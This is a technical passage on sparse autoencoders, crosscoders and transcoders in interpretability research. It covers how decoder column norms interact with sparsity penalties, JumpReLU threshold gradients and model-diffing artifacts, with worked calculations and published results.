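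The pre-activation loss is linear in the gap between threshold and pre-activation, so each latent's loss can simply be multiplied by the length of its decoder column. Rescaling a latent multiplies the gap by some number and divides the column length by the same number, which leaves the product unchanged.

An L0 penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, whatever the size of its activation. In the one-latent example, the loss is $(s - f)^2 + \lambda$ whenever the latent is active, so the best activation is $s$ and there is no shrinkage. Rescaling does not change the number of active latents, so the penalty does not need to be weighted by column length. In the JumpReLU SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, and the other parameters are trained only on the reconstruction error.

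TopK doesn't penalize magnitude either, so it doesn't need a decoder norm rule to enforce sparsity, but its choice of latents depends on scale if decoder columns can have any length. Suppose one latent would contribute a vector of length 4 through a column of length 1, and another a vector of length 3 through a column of length 0.5. Their activations are 4 and 6, so TopK with k = 1 keeps the second, although it contributes less. Unit-length columns prevent this, as does ranking latents by activation times column length.

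### The JumpReLU gradient is not invariant

The loss can be invariant to rescaling while the training procedure is not. JumpReLU switches on suddenly, so its exact derivative gives the threshold no useful gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute an estimate. Whenever the pre-activation lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold, the training code treats the derivative of the activation with respect to the threshold as

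$$-\frac{\theta_i}{\varepsilon}$$

and elsewhere as zero. Averaged over a batch, this estimates how the expected loss would change if the threshold moved. The bandwidth $\varepsilon$ sets a compromise, since a narrow window contains few inputs and gives noisy estimates, while a wide one includes inputs that are not really near the threshold and biases them.

Both Rajamanoharan and colleagues and Anthropic use one fixed bandwidth for all latents. With Anthropic's $\varepsilon$ of 2, a latent with a threshold of 2 learns that threshold from pre-activations between 1 and 3. If we multiply its encoder and threshold by ten and divide its decoder column by ten, the threshold becomes 20 and the window runs from 19 to 21, which is 1.9 to 2.1 on the old scale. The SAE computes the same function with the same loss, but the latent now learns its threshold from a range a tenth as wide. Rescaling in the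 other direction would widen the range tenfold and include inputs on which the latent is far from firing.

Dividing the bandwidth by each latent's column length would restore the invariance. The older rule of unit-length columns also avoids the problem, because it prevents a latent from changing its scale relative to its window. This is a small argument for that rule, though there seems to be no published measurement of how much the mismatch matters. Bandwidths vary widely. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that 0.001 worked well across models and layers, while Anthropic uses 2, but these values are not directly comparable because the two groups scale their data differently.

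### Crosscoders and the lengths of several columns

An ordinary SAE works on one layer of one model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a version that reads from several layers, or from the same layer of several models, and reconstructs all of them. Each latent has a single activation $f_i$ but a separate decoder vector $d_i^l$ for every layer or model $l$. The penalty adds up the lengths:

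$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \|d_i^l\|_2$$

The obvious alternative is to join a latent's decoder vectors end to end and take the length of the result:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \sqrt{\sum_l \|d_i^l\|_2^2}$$

If a latent has two decoder vectors of lengths 3 and 4, an activation of 1 gives a penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, of $3 + 4 = 7$ when the lengths are summed and $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ when the two vectors are joined into one and its length is used.

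Both penalties are invariant to rescaling, but rescaling divides all of a latent's decoder vectors by the same number, so it preserves the ratios between their norms. For example, it can turn norms of 3 and 4 into 0.3 and 0.4, but not into 1 and 1. These ratios are therefore part of what the crosscoder computes. Fixing every decoder vector at length one would set all the ratios to one and force each latent to contribute equally to every layer or model, so the proof that the two decoder rules have the same minima would no longer apply.

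A milder constraint would preserve the equivalence, but in a crosscoder the choice of constraint determines which weighted penalty a plain L1 penalty equals. If the lengths of each latent's vectors must add up to one, lengths of 3 and 4 become 3/7 and 4/7, and plain L1 equals the penalty weighted by the sum of the lengths. If the joined vector must have length one, they become 0.6 and 0.8, and plain L1 equals the penalty weighted by the joined vector's length.

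Lindsey and colleagues analyzed the relative lengths of each latent's decoder vectors. In a crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer model, most latents had their longest decoder vector at one particular layer and shorter ones before and after it. They also trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The relative lengths separated the latents into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those specific to the base model, and those specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model-specific group contained between four and five thousand latents. These latents might represent what the model had gained or lost in fine-tuning, although most of them were hard to interpret.

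"Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing" weights each latent's sparsity penalty by the sum of its decoder norms across layers or models, partly because the sum favours latents specific to one layer or model, and partly because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. Using the norm of the concatenated decoder vectors instead gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and overall L0, so the paper suggests it where neither layer- or model-specific latents nor comparison with separate SAEs matters.

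### Why the sum produces one-sided latents

A small calculation shows the bias towards specific latents. Suppose a concept has size 5 in the chat model and size 2 in the base model, and one latent represents it in both. Let $A$ and $B$ be the lengths of its contributions to the base and chat reconstructions. Under the sum, the loss is

$$(2 - A)^2 + (5 - B)^2 + \lambda(A + B)$$

The penalty reduces each contribution separately by up to $\lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 5$ the best values are $A = 0$ and $B = 2.5$, so the base decoder vector vanishes and the latent appears to belong to the chat model alone. Under the joined length, the penalty is $\lambda\sqrt{A^2 + B^2}$ and the best values are about $A = 1.07$ and $B = 2.68$. Both are too small, but their ratio is still 2 to 5.

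Shrinkage does more harm in a crosscoder than in an ordinary SAE because it distorts the comparison between models that the crosscoder is meant to make. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later Anthropic note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, confirms that weighting the penalty by the sum of the models' decoder norms encourages latents exclusive to one model, and that using the norm of the concatenated decoder vectors does not produce them. Switching to the concatenated norm is therefore not a simple fix, since concepts that really are new to one model might also go unmarked.

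Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and that many responded to unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent is penalized twice but also reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive latent has to represent more things to be as useful. In a toy model, exclusive latents fired unusually often when the number of latents was similar to or smaller than the number of true features, but not when it was much larger. To counter this, they forced about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents to have the same decoder vector in both models and reduced the penalty on them to 0.1 to 0.2 times its usual value. These latents captured much of what the models had in common, and most of the remaining exclusive latents became interpretable.

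### Testing whether model-specific latents are real

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, asked whether the exclusive latents were really exclusive. They trained crosscoders on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and sorted latents by their relative length difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|_2 - \|d^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|_2,\ \|d^{\text{base}}\|_2)}\right)$$

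A base vector of length 3 and a chat vector of length 4 give $\Delta = 0.625$. A latent counted as chat-only if $\Delta$ was at least 0.9, meaning its base vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

They identified two ways in which the L1 crosscoder could mislabel a latent. In Complete Shrinkage, the case calculated above, the penalty removes a base vector that would have been useful. In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept between a chat-only latent and one or more other latents in the base model. The sum of lengths does not discourage this split. A shared latent with lengths 3 and 4 incurs a penalty of 7, and so do two separate latents, one of length 3 for the base model and one of length 4 for the chat model. With the joined length, the penalty would be 5 for the shared latent and 7 for the pair. L0 would also be lower for the shared latent, at 1 rather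 than 2.

The split can even reduce the number of latents needed. If a concept sometimes occurs in both models and sometimes in only one, a clean description needs three latents: one shared, one for the chat model and one for the base model. Two single-model latents can represent the concept with the same loss, but then the chat-only latent also fires on inputs where the base model has the concept.

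To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how well a chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. For latent $j$ they found the best scale

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $h^{\text{base}}$ is the base model's activation vector, and divided it by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the base model's reconstruction error, with latent $j$'s own contribution left out, reveals Complete Shrinkage. Repeating it on the reconstruction reveals Latent Decoupling. They accepted a latent as truly chat-specific if the error ratio was below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio below 0.5. The latent for the concept of sizes 5 and 2 would fail,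 with an error ratio of 0.4.

They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on lengths. It keeps the latents with the highest scaled activations, here $f_j$ times the sum of the two lengths. Both crosscoders had about 100 active latents per input. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, and counted a label as false if the ratio was above 0.6:

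| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

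The BatchTopK crosscoder has far fewer latents labeled as exclusive than the L1 crosscoder, but no fewer that are truly exclusive. Among the 3,176 Gemma latents with the highest $\Delta$ in each crosscoder, 301 from BatchTopK had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 from L1.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether relative length predicts a latent's effect on behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close its predictions came to the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the higher-$\Delta$ half of the selected BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap, and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-$\Delta$ latents did no better than the rest. Using all the latents closed 78% of the gap with either crosscoder, so the L1 crosscoder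 had captured the difference between the models about as well, but its column lengths did not show which latents carried that difference.

The L1 penalty is the likely cause, but it wasn't the only difference, since the BatchTopK crosscoder also had an auxiliary loss for dead latents. Without the penalty, the choice between sum and joined length mattered little. Ranking by joined length did not produce more chat-specific latents. Letting each model choose its own active latents produced more chat-only ones, but these had more decoupling. Column length could still affect training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the BatchTopK crosscoder converged only after the team lowered the starting lengths from 1.0 to 0.3.

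Some of the one-sided pairs may also reflect real differences. The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction, and in about 60% of these pairs the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. The two models may represent such a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts, and neither a shared nor an exclusive label describes that well.

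### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the output of an MLP layer (the part of each layer that contains the neurons) from its input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They applied the January 2025 tanh penalty to each latent's activation times the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. They found that JumpReLU with tanh did modestly better than the alternatives on reconstruction error and L0, but suspected that other combinations could do about as well.

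Weighting the sparsity penalty by the joined length of a latent's decoder vectors, rather than the sum of their lengths, penalizes the latent less for writing to many layers. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers has a joined length of 4, while the lengths sum to 16. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that common sparsity penalties can reward explanations that skip steps. In a toy model that computes a logical function in two stages, the cross-layer transcoder produced the right outputs but replaced the second stage with direct connections from the first. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different mechanisms for the same behaviour.

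One proposed fix is to go back to the sum of lengths. For strong latents, this should help less than the figures of 4 and 16 suggest, because the tanh penalty is nearly flat there. If $c$ is 4, as in the January recipe, a latent that contributes a vector of length 1 to a single layer already incurs 99.9% of the maximum penalty. Writing to 15 more layers can add at most 0.1% under either rule, whereas activating a second such latent would roughly double the total. In an informal trial on transcoders for the open model Qwen 3, switching to the sum made little difference to how activity was spread over the layers, which fits this calculation. It also widened the range of column lengths, which made $c$ harder to set.

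### Current practice

Open-source tools now support several sparsity penalties that treat decoder column norms differently. Decode Research's guide to the SAELens library describes two losses for JumpReLU SAEs, Google DeepMind's L0 penalty and Anthropic's tanh penalty, and recommends adding the pre-activation loss to the latter. The guide describes the tanh version as a bit easier to train, though it has more settings. The L0 version needs more tuning and works best with at least two billion training tokens.

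Copying such settings can change the scale of a latent relative to its bandwidth. Anthropic's note initializes the logarithm of the threshold to 0.1, so the threshold starts at about 1.1. SAELens's example, which is meant to match Anthropic's setup, starts the threshold itself at 0.1. With a bandwidth of 2, a latent initially learns from pre-activations between 0.1 and 2.1 in Anthropic's setup, and between −0.9 and 1.1 in SAELens's example.

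Some designs also still need unit-length decoder columns for reasons unrelated to sparsity. SAELens requires columns to start at length one in matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time. After each choice, the SAE takes what remains of the input, $r$, and subtracts its projection onto the chosen latent's column, $d$. It computes this projection as $(r \cdot d)\,d$, which is correct only when $d$ has length one. With a column of length 2, the SAE would subtract four times the projection.
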